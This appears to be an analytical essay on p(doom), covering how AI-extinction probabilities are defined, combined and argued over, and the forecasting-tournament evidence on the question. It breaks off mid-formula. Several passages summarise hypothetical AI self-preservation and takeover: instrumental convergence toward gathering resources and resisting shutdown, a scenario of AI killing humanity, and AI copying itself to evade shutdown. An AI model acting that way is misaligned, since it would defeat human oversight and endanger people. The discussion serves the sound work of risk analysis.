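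Forecasts can affect what they predict. Suppose that in Maya's example the public trusts one forecaster so much that the chance of a halt always equals the risk that forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 20%, the chance of a halt is 20% and the true risk is 50%. If the forecaster announces 50%, the true risk falls to 35%. Only an announcement of 40% matches the true risk, because a 40% chance of a halt produces a 40% risk. So a single figure can be coherent even when it changes the outcome, provided the forecaster allows for its influence. But the 40% would be a poor reason to relax, because the risk is that low only if people are alarmed enough to act.

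Most forecasters have no such influence. People who defend unconditional estimates on LessWrong argue that the difference between one person's best and worst choices might change p(doom) by less than 0.01 percentage points, so that person can forecast the outcome much as a spectator would. This answers the claim that the estimate is incoherent, but it doesn't apply to a president or the head of an AI company, whose choices may matter a great deal. It is also misleading for groups, because a thousand people who each reduced the risk by 0.01 points would together reduce it by 10 points. Some people on LessWrong add that those who reason alike tend to act alike, so each should treat the choice as the group's. Others doubt that different people's decisions are linked closely enough for this to matter.

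### Asking about policy instead

As a replacement for p(doom), Yudkowsky proposes the question: "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?"

One commenter answered that if AGI requires models several orders of magnitude larger than today's, he would want a permanent global halt, enforced by a military treaty between China and the United States. If it takes only a training run costing less than $50 million and a few papers' worth of ideas, he thinks perhaps no policy would be enough. His answer shows that he thinks the outcome depends on how much computing power AGI needs, which a p(doom) of 70% would not show.

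Other commenters found the question badly posed. They asked whose policy it referred to, since the answer might be a treaty, American regulations, or a change of mind among the leading researchers at the largest laboratories. There may also be no policy that is both necessary and sufficient. If either of two treaties would work, neither is necessary. One critic compared the question to asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France within 50 years, and thought it would be more useful to ask which policies best supported peace, and how.

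The question also doesn't specify how safe is safe enough. A policy that reduces the risk to 10% may cost far less than one that reduces it to 1%, and no policy will reduce it to zero. One commenter thought this objection pedantic, because someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge, not the probability that a new one will work. Others proposed standards, such as reducing the risk from AI to about that of nuclear war. Another commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying that he would accept any solution with a 50% chance of doom or less, but couldn't find the source. Each of these standards is itself a probability of doom, so people who answer Yudkowsky's question still need rough estimates of the risk under different policies, although they no longer need to combine them into a single number.

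Talking about policy may still help people who disagree about principles. A commenter described an argument about the value of free speech that made no progress until he suggested specific mechanisms for social media. He and his opponent then quickly agreed.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Anyone averaging people's estimates needs to know how each person arrived at theirs. Harms distinguishes his inside view, the estimate he gets from his own model of the world, from his outside view, the estimate he holds after allowing for his ignorance and for what others think. He told Shapira that someone predicting his behaviour should ask for the outside view, and someone averaging opinions should ask for the inside view.

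Published estimates can be hard to combine when some people have already adjusted theirs for other people's opinions. Hinton, for example, has given two figures, above 50% on his own reasoning and 10–20% after allowing for what others think. Suppose one person's reasoning gives 50% and two others' gives 5% each. The average is 20%. If the first person hears the others and reports 20% instead, the average of the published figures falls to 10%, because the two lower opinions are counted twice. If all three adjust to 20%, the average is still 20%, but a reader may mistake their agreement for three independent findings.

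Harms says that someone trying to learn from him should ask for his likelihood ratio rather than either figure. A p(doom) combines the evidence a person has seen with what they believed beforehand. A pessimist who began at 95% might read about a safety technique and drop to 79%. Their odds of doom would fall from 19:1 to about 3.8:1, which means they think the evidence is about five times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. A listener who started at 20% and trusted this judgement should fall to about 5%. A listener who heard only "79%" and moved towards it would become more worried, even though the evidence was reassuring.

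Likelihood ratios can be double-counted too. A listener who had already read about the technique should not reduce their estimate again. And few people could separate their prior beliefs from a lifetime of evidence about technology and human nature. The method works best for recent, specific evidence, which a listener can ask for without mentioning p(doom).

### Shapira's defence

Shapira agrees that if everyone's estimate lay between 10% and 90%, the difference between 30% and 70% would hardly be worth debating. But by his count, more than a third of his guests either give a figure such as 0.1% or get stuck on whether such probabilities make sense. He compares asking for someone's p(doom) to asking how likely the Earth is to be round, because the answer quickly shows whether they share his basic picture of the world. He wants to know whether their estimate is below, within or above the 10–90%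 range, and thinks the answer gives him about one bit of information, roughly as much as a well-chosen yes-or-no question would.

Shapira's main example is Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025). Tegmark, a professor at MIT, wanted to ban developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. Ball, a former White House adviser, opposed a ban. Shapira says the debate became much clearer when Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%, and Shapira thinks these figures explain most of their disagreement about policy.

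Differences in p(doom) probably explain some of the disagreement over what to do. A measure that seems absurdly drastic at 0.1% can seem modest at 90%. But Ines would oppose a halt at 50%, and she would oppose one with a p(doom) above 90% if she thought the risk was 91% with continued development and 95% under a halt. The number is more useful for showing that two people disagree about the danger than for predicting what either would do about it.

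*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the number more modestly, as a way to open a conversation about reasons. It suggests that people will want to know why a Nobel-winning scientist thinks AI has a high chance of killing everyone. It accepts that people mean different things by the term and adjust their answers to one another's, but holds that even a badly calibrated answer can be useful as long as somebody asks for the reasons behind it.

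### If everyone stated definitions and conditions

People could avoid some of this confusion by giving separate figures for extinction and existential catastrophe. Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, points out that a future in which humanity keeps the Solar System but loses the rest of the 4 billion reachable galaxies may not count as doom, though it is an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

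Everyone could instead answer the question, "What is the probability that AI will have killed every human by 2100 if no government restricts its development?" This would remove the ambiguity about the event and most of the ambiguity about action. It would also weaken the charge of fatalism, because the condition implies that governments have a choice. But the person worried about takeover and the person worried about pandemics could still give the same answer. Respondents would be no better calibrated, Yudkowsky would still think the question forced his intuitions into an unnatural form, and people could still copy one another's answers.

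People might be less likely to use their answer to a more careful question as a sign of group membership, if only because a longer question is harder to repeat in conversation. One commenter on Yudkowsky's thread thinks p(doom) spread because people could use it in both tweets and shouted conversations. More careful versions have not caught on in the same way. In 2021 Rob Bensinger sent about 117 people working on long-term AI risk two questions that distinguished between possible causes of a much worse future, and in 2023 he made a chart covering many more views. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* says the chart is too complex for anything but an occasional survey.

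## Which way ignorance points: how low and high estimators argue

Low and high estimators often agree that nobody knows how much more powerful AI would behave, but they draw opposite conclusions. Low estimators think extinction would require many unlikely events, so they keep its probability small until someone produces strong evidence otherwise. High estimators think an agent more capable than people and outside their control is dangerous by default, and they won't lower their estimates until someone shows that it is safe.

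### Two starting points

Low estimators often cite the maxim that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Homeland Security News Wire applies it to Dario Amodei's warning in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The article accepts that such possibilities deserve serious investigation, but points out that the severity of an outcome is a poor guide to its probability. This is a good reason not to raise an estimate just because extinction would be terrible, but it doesn't show that the probability is low. Whether a claim seems extraordinary depends on what the listener already believes. Someone who thinks more capable agents usually displace less capable ones may find human survival the more surprising prediction.

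Low estimators can cite the history in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). People have expected nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming to destroy civilisation, and none has. The article concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately.

Four false alarms are weak evidence by themselves. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting from a short record, gives an event a probability of 1/(n + 2) after n cases in which it didn't happen. After four cases that is 1/6, or about 17%, and it takes 98 cases to bring the figure down to 1%. The rule assumes that every possible frequency of doom is equally likely, which amounts to a 50% chance before any evidence. Low estimators would reject that assumption, but then their low figure comes mainly from the probability they started with rather than the false alarms.

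The high starting point relies on an argument about how capable agents behave. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives several reasons to expect a powerful AI to be dangerous, even without hostility or consciousness, unless people solve the problem of aligning it. High intelligence can go with almost any goal. Most open-ended goals give an AI reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off (instrumental convergence). People can't state exactly what they value, so they give AI systems imperfect measures of it, and a powerful system may push those measures to extremes. Competition encourages companies to hand decisions to AI, and an AI that already controls critical decisions won't let anyone reprogram it.

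The paper adds that there is only one way to get an AI's goals right and many ways to get them wrong. This argument supports a high probability only if all the ways are about equally likely. There are many more ways to build a bridge that falls down than one that stays up, yet most bridges stay up, because engineers don't choose designs at random. A high estimator can reply that engineers learned from the bridges that fell, whereas people might not get a second try after losing control of AI. So part of the disagreement is about whether developers can find the dangerous mistakes in systems too weak to take over.

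Ignorance alone is no reason to prefer one of these starting points over another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with a factory that makes cubes. Suppose all we know is that their sides are at most 2 cm long. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides of 1 cm or less. But if every volume up to 8 cm³ is equally likely, only an eighth of them do.

The same thing happens with AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks four questions about transformative AI, which it defines as AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people:

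- Will it arrive?
- Will it take over?
- Will its goals be misaligned from the start?
- If its goals are good at first, will it fail to correct them when circumstances change?

These questions lead to five outcomes, two of which are doom. A person who knows nothing could give doom 50%, because it either happens or doesn't. They could give it 40%, because it is two of the five outcomes. Or they could answer each question with 50% and get 19%, which the paper calls the "radically agnostic" scenario.

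### How listing steps lowers the answer

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has long objected to the number of assumptions in arguments for doom. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him describing a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another".

If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If each has an 80% chance, the probability is 0.8⁶, or 26%, which is about 17 times as high. titotal notes that multiplying many uncertain estimates tends to produce a lognormal distribution, whose values can range over several orders of magnitude.

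The best-known staged estimate for AI comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He used six steps, each conditional on the ones before, to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% |
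| People have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. Moderate increases at several steps could produce a change of that size. For example, raising the first five figures to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% would bring the product to 10.4%.

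Critics of such estimates say that a long list of steps almost forces a low answer, a problem Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump, then leading the polls, would win the Republican presidential nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver listed the stages Trump would have to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and concluded that his overall chance was 2%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later acknowledged that his reasoning had been wrong.

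titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was to overlook the connection between the stages. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose there was a one in three chance that Trump had strong, lasting support, which would give him a 90% chance at each stage. Otherwise his chance at each stage was 30%. His chance of surviving the first stage was then 50%, as Silver said. But surviving it would be evidence of strong support, so his chance at the second stage would rise to 66%, and at the third to 79%. His chance of surviving all six would be about 18%, not 1.6%.

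Steps towards an AI catastrophe may be connected in the same way. If alignment turns out to be much harder than developers expect, deployed systems are more likely to seek power, and people are less likely to be able to stop them. A forecaster who estimates each step separately may therefore give figures that are too low for the later steps. Carlsmith guarded against this by making each figure conditional on the earlier steps, but it is hard to imagine that five unlikely things have already happened and then judge how likely the sixth is.

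Forecasters can also lower the result by dividing the same event more finely. A single step with a 50% chance equals two steps with about a 71% chance each. Someone who splits the step in two but still gives each part 50% halves the answer without learning anything. A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, answering 50% to every question gives an 18.75% chance of doom, of which 12.5 points come from an AI that is misaligned from the start and 6.25 from an AI that starts with good goals but can't correct them.

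A high estimator can use the same arithmetic in reverse. If humanity survives only when six safeguards all hold, and each has a 50% chance of holding, the probability of survival is only 1.6%. But in the model that Grossi reworked, any one of four safeguards was enough. Multiplying probabilities can't show whether humanity needs all of its safeguards or only one, because that depends on facts about AI and institutions.

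Staged estimates can still be useful. titotal points out that an event requiring several significant steps is less likely than one requiring only one or two, and that ignoring this would have led people to overestimate the chances of earlier candidates who were briefly popular, such as Herman Cain. Silver's miss was also a single forecast, so it can't show that the method usually fails.

### How humility raises the answer

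titotal illustrates the opposite mistake with an imaginary friend called Ed. Someone asks Ed for the probability that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a caldera-forming eruption in the next 50 years. Ed says he knows little about supervolcanoes, so it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't erupt. He therefore says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, or 0.007%, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

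Ed has assumed that his ignorance makes an event fairly likely. If he gave the same answer for a hundred unfamiliar disasters, he would be predicting that about five of them will happen within 50 years. titotal adds that people can know an event's probability is tiny without knowing exactly what it is, as with the chance that Vladimir Putin will slip on a banana peel and die next year.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which titotal quotes, makes a similar argument about technology for deflecting asteroids, which someone might misuse to steer one into the Earth. The post calls it overconfident to put the chance of this happening this century below 1 in 10,000. titotal disagrees, because very few people want to kill billions, the project would need dozens or hundreds of people to cooperate, and hitting the Earth is harder than missing it. This reply is itself a list of steps, and it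 is convincing because people know a good deal about each step.

Ed's mistake shows that ignorance doesn't justify saying 5%, but it doesn't show that the risk from AI is small. We can call Ed wrong only because Yellowstone has a record of three such eruptions in about 2.1 million years, or one every 700,000 years. AI has no comparable record, so the same 5% could be far too high or far too low. Unlike Ed, many high estimators also base their figure on how they think a catastrophe would come about, and anyone who wants to reject the figure has to answer that argument.

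### Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026, Pinker and Scott Alexander argued publicly about AI and who bore the burden of proof. On 20 September, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calling formal debates a spectator sport. He repeated that most doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns human bodies into paperclips because making paperclips is its only goal. Alexander answered with his own letter, and Pinker replied at length in November.

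Pinker first argues that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however hard intelligence is to define. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also compares "smarter" to "bigger", which is vague when comparing a tall person with a fat one but clear when comparing a person with a cruise ship.

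Some evidence on these claims about AI is now available. By 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and he says Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter by IT之家.

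Alexander also places the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI to stop short of human ability. He writes that the "default hypothesis" is that each generation of GPT will be better than the last. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has a compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, including just below human level.

But not knowing where a limit is doesn't show that it is far away. Suppose AI would need four more generations to become powerful enough to threaten humanity, and each has a 20% chance of failing to arrive even if the one before it did. AI is unlikely to stop at any particular generation, yet the chance that all four arrive is only 0.8⁴, or 41%. Alexander could reply that steady progress from GPT-2 to GPT-6 suggests a much smaller chance of stopping at each generation. That would be a good reply, but it relies on evidence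 about AI rather than on a default.

An AI that surpassed people also wouldn't necessarily harm them. IT之家 reports that Pinker thinks scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser are based on confusing intelligence with the desire to dominate. The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI whose only goal was to finish a task might still gather resources or resist being switched off because this would help it finish. Researchers can look for such behaviour in AI systems not trained for it, so evidence could change people's views on this part of the argument too.

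In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) opens his second reply with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote. In one ending, a superintelligent AI cures most diseases, comes to see people as an impediment, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, higher than the betting odds on Marco Rubio becoming the next Republican presidential nominee. He adds that 2027, then about six weeks away, was the year Alexander and his co-authors considered most likely.

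However, the passage Pinker quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, so people being alive at the end of 2027 wouldn't refute it. A story that detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, but that puts no upper limit on the total risk, because humanity could die out in some other way. A story's vividness isn't a reason to raise an estimate either.

Pinker and Alexander disagree more about probability than about policy. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander wants better safety research too, but he would also slow AI development through international agreements.

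### Who should bear the burden of proof?

In a note to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who use high estimates to call for government restrictions on AI must defend those estimates and answer concerns that they are biased upwards. Their reason is that such restrictions limit people's freedom. They say they would examine low estimates just as closely if anyone used them to justify restrictions.

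A reader commented on the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", because if forecasts of extinction are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or likely to increase the risk. The reader accepted that policies should do some good even if the risk is negligible, but suggested that they should also do good if the risk is high.

A burden of proof determines how people should act when they are unsure, not what they should believe. A jury that acquits because of reasonable doubt may still think the defendant is probably guilty. Similarly, a government could decide not to restrict AI because the danger is unproven, but that wouldn't justify telling the public that the risk is small.

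Democracies also assign the burden of proof differently in different areas. A government that wants to ban a book has to justify the ban, but a company that wants to sell a new medicine first has to show that it is safe enough. People who think of AI models mainly as information will prefer the rule for books, and those who think of them as potentially dangerous products will prefer the one for medicines. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge a danger in waiting, since concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late to act on.

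### Expected value and Pascal's wager

Some advocates of restrictions avoid the burden of proof by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths.

The totals become far larger when people count everyone who might ever live. If extinction would prevent 10³⁰ future lives, a one-in-a-trillion probability still means 10¹⁸ expected lives lost, and preventing extinction outweighs everything else governments do. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs anything they would give up by believing.

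A standard reply to Pascal's wager is that some other god might punish people for believing in the wrong one, and nobody can say which god is more likely to exist. The same reply applies to AI when the probabilities are minute. If a policy has a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, it may also have a similarly small chance of causing it, and nobody knows which is more likely.

At 10%, the comparison with Pascal's wager mostly fails. The expected loss is 800 million living people, so the calculation doesn't need enormous numbers of future lives. People also buy insurance against dangers far less likely than this. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would be high enough to make AI a top priority. But they argue that nobody has justified the 10%, which is a separate objection from the comparison with Pascal's wager.

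Pascal's problem can return even if the overall risk is high, because a policy's expected value depends on how much it changes the risk. A donation that lowers a 10% risk by one part in a trillion prevents less than one expected death among people alive today, so it too would seem important only if we counted a vast future population. A treaty that halved the risk would seem important even if we counted only people alive today.

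Some people doubt that the exact figure matters much. A commenter on Hanania's article thinks a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because people should try to reduce either risk by several orders of magnitude. This argument is reasonable for research and other fairly cheap measures, but less persuasive if reducing the risk that far means giving up the benefits of advanced AI.

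### How much risk to accept for faster growth

*The Economics of p(doom)* asks how much extinction risk a benevolent planner, acting for all of humanity, would accept in exchange for the faster growth that transformative AI could bring. It concludes that the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to build such AI if the risk couldn't be eliminated. This result depends largely on how far additional wealth can improve people's lives.

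The paper measures the value of consumption with the function

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and θ measures aversion to risk. When θ = 1, the formula becomes ln C. Extinction has a value of zero. If θ is 1 or less, enough growth can raise u(C) without limit. If θ is greater than 1, u(C) can never exceed 1/(θ − 1), however rich people become. The authors prefer values above 1, citing studies of individual behaviour.

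The following calculation uses this function but is much simpler than the paper's model. Suppose people now consume 20 times what they need to survive. Without transformative AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year, the paper's figure. If people build it, either everyone dies immediately or consumption grows by 25% a year forever. The planner gives future benefits 2% less weight for each year of delay. If W₀ is the total value without the AI and W₁ is the total value if people build it and survive, the planner should accept any risk below 1 − W₀/W₁.

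| Risk aversion (θ) | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 13% |
| 2 | 2.3% |

With θ = 2, current consumption already has a value of 0.95 out of a possible 1. Unlimited wealth could add only 0.05, whereas extinction would lose everything. With θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of value, without limit, so the planner will accept a very large risk of extinction. Giving more weight to the future widens the gap between the two planners. If the yearly discount is 0.2%, the planner with θ = 2 accepts an extinction risk of only about 0.5%, while the planner with θ = 1 accepts 91%.

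In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A planner who accepts a risk of up to 2.3% would go ahead on the superforecasters' estimate but not on the experts', while one who accepts up to 75% would go ahead on either. The comparison is rough because the estimates also cover futures in which nobody builds transformative AI.

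The paper's planner has more reason for caution, because its model includes dangers that build up after an AI takeover. But the planner in the simple calculation might accept more risk if AI also brought medical advances that lengthened lives. The authors call applying this kind of function to extinction "uncharted territory", since it assumes that how people spread their spending over time also shows how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Individuals may take chances with their own lives that they wouldn't want anyone to take with the whole species. The authors also expect a few political leaders and company executives to make the real decision, and suggest that these people are unusually willing to take risks.

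### Policies that work at any estimate

The policies that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, which do more good than harm even if the risk of extinction is negligible, avoid much of the argument about ignorance. Suppose a policy costs c, has ordinary benefits b, and reduces the probability of extinction from p to (1 − r)p. If L is the loss from extinction, the policy's net value is

b − c + rpL.

A policy is worth adopting whatever p(doom) is if its benefits other than reducing extinction risk exceed its cost and it doesn't increase that risk. Better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases could meet these conditions, because people need protection from both even if AI never threatens humanity. People with low and high estimates could support these defences for different reasons. The same may be true of much of the safety engineering that Pinker recommends.

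A halt to AI development is harder to justify this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a long halt would cost £40 trillion in lost growth, have no ordinary benefits, and halve the risk of extinction. If the loss from extinction is £8,000 trillion, or £1 million for each person alive, the halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%. At 0.12%, the median of the sceptical group discussed earlier, the expected benefit is £4.8 trillion, far less than the cost. At 20%, the worried group's median, the expected benefit is £800 trillion.

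Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk, which would make r negative. If they are right, a higher p(doom) makes a halt look worse, so high and low estimators should both oppose it.

If governments adopt only policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible, they are in effect treating it as negligible. If the risk is actually high, that could leave most of it in place. For example, if such policies reduced a 20% risk by a tenth, an 18% risk would remain.

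Governments can narrow the gap by preparing for decisions they aren't ready to make. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. To prepare for a possible halt, a government could apply this idea by developing ways to monitor large AI projects and negotiating in advance how countries would verify an agreement. These preparations would cost much less than a halt, so they could be worthwhile even if the risk were much lower. Some people may still object to them, for example because they could increase state surveillance of companies. Even after making these preparations, a government would need to judge whether the risk was closer to 0.12% or 20%, and whether a halt would reduce it, before ordering one.

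## Whether a forecasting record shows who is right

One way to choose between the estimates of 0.12% and 20% is to compare the two sides' forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity in 2022. In 2023 it asked 22 people with opposing views on AI to work out why they disagreed, and in 2025 it scored the first tournament questions to resolve.

### The 2022 tournament

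The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. These two figures seem to be swapped, because the table in the same post lists 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI. The experts came from several fields, and only 29 AI experts estimated the risk of extinction by AI.

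Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, wrote down their reasons and revised both with teammates. They could win prizes for reasons that improved other people's forecasts. For forecasts about dates after 2030, the institute rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, because waiting for the outcomes would take too long. The median forecasts for AI were as follows.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
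|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Extinction here included any fall in the population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts' median probability of extinction was about 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about eight times for 2100. Both groups would still have given AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

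Individual participants disagreed much more than the medians suggest, with answers on extinction by AI differing at least a hundredfold. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for extinction from all causes looked narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones. Those intervals show how precisely the tournament measured each group's median, not the spread of individual answers.

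Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan to produce agreement by combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed because they faced no embarrassing score for a forecast about 2100. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

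The contrast between short-range and long-range forecasts could arise without bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. Misjudging other people's views is better evidence of bias, though it could also come from spending too much time with like-minded people.

Several participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the question in the meantime. Another said they had never changed their mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. Of the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42%, compared with 9%). Their median may therefore be a poor guide to what specialists generally believe.

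### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, a study that opponents carry out together. Nine superforecasters and two domain experts were sceptical of the risk. The other eleven participants, all experts, were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and other effective altruists had recommended the concerned group.

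The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes.

| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned group |
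|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2% | 2.4–55% |

The study defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than usual, so an AI ruling over billions of people would not have counted. Besides extinction, it counted only a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

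Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the sceptics' arguments caused little of this change. Three of the six were encouraged by how governments and the public responded to AI after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned learning something relevant to the argument itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

Disagreement of this kind also occurs outside AI. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

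The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely a set of bad outcomes was over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the groups differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

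The thousand-year question changed both the period and the event, so the answers to it don't show that the two groups disagreed only about timing. A miserable future is much easier to imagine than human extinction. When the researchers kept the date at 2100 and asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before then, the medians were 1% and 32%. That gap is smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, but still very large.

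### Do sceptics know the arguments?

After the tournament, Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months. The largest piece of evidence for this kind of explanation is Field's survey of 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

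Field asked respondents how well they knew several concepts from AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the concept better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks. Similarly, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest.

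Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. The safety researchers in the sample could also explain part of the pattern, since they know the terms and chose to work on the problem. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

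Field also had participants read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Their views hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate rose by 0.02 percentage points. By the end, each group could list the other's main arguments much as that group listed them itself. This is fairly strong evidence that these sceptics' doubts, at least, weren't due to a lack of information.

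A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed one gap in their understanding. The concerned group's own list began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, but the sceptics' version of that list left this claim out. The sceptics' own case began with the claim that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Each group thought the outcome its opponents expected would require a long chain of events, but only the concerned group showed that it had noticed the other side making the same kind of argument.

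### Looking for a question that would change minds

Rosenberg and colleagues wanted questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. Participants gave ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four.

A good crux is a question whose answer is uncertain and would change a forecaster's estimate. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show it can copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. These figures are consistent because 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

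The researchers measured a crux's value of information by how much Alice would expect the answer to change her estimate. Let u be her present estimate, c the chance of a yes, and u₁ and u₀ her estimates after a yes and a no. The following formula reproduces their figures:

value = c·D(u₁, u) + (1 − c)·D(u₀, u),

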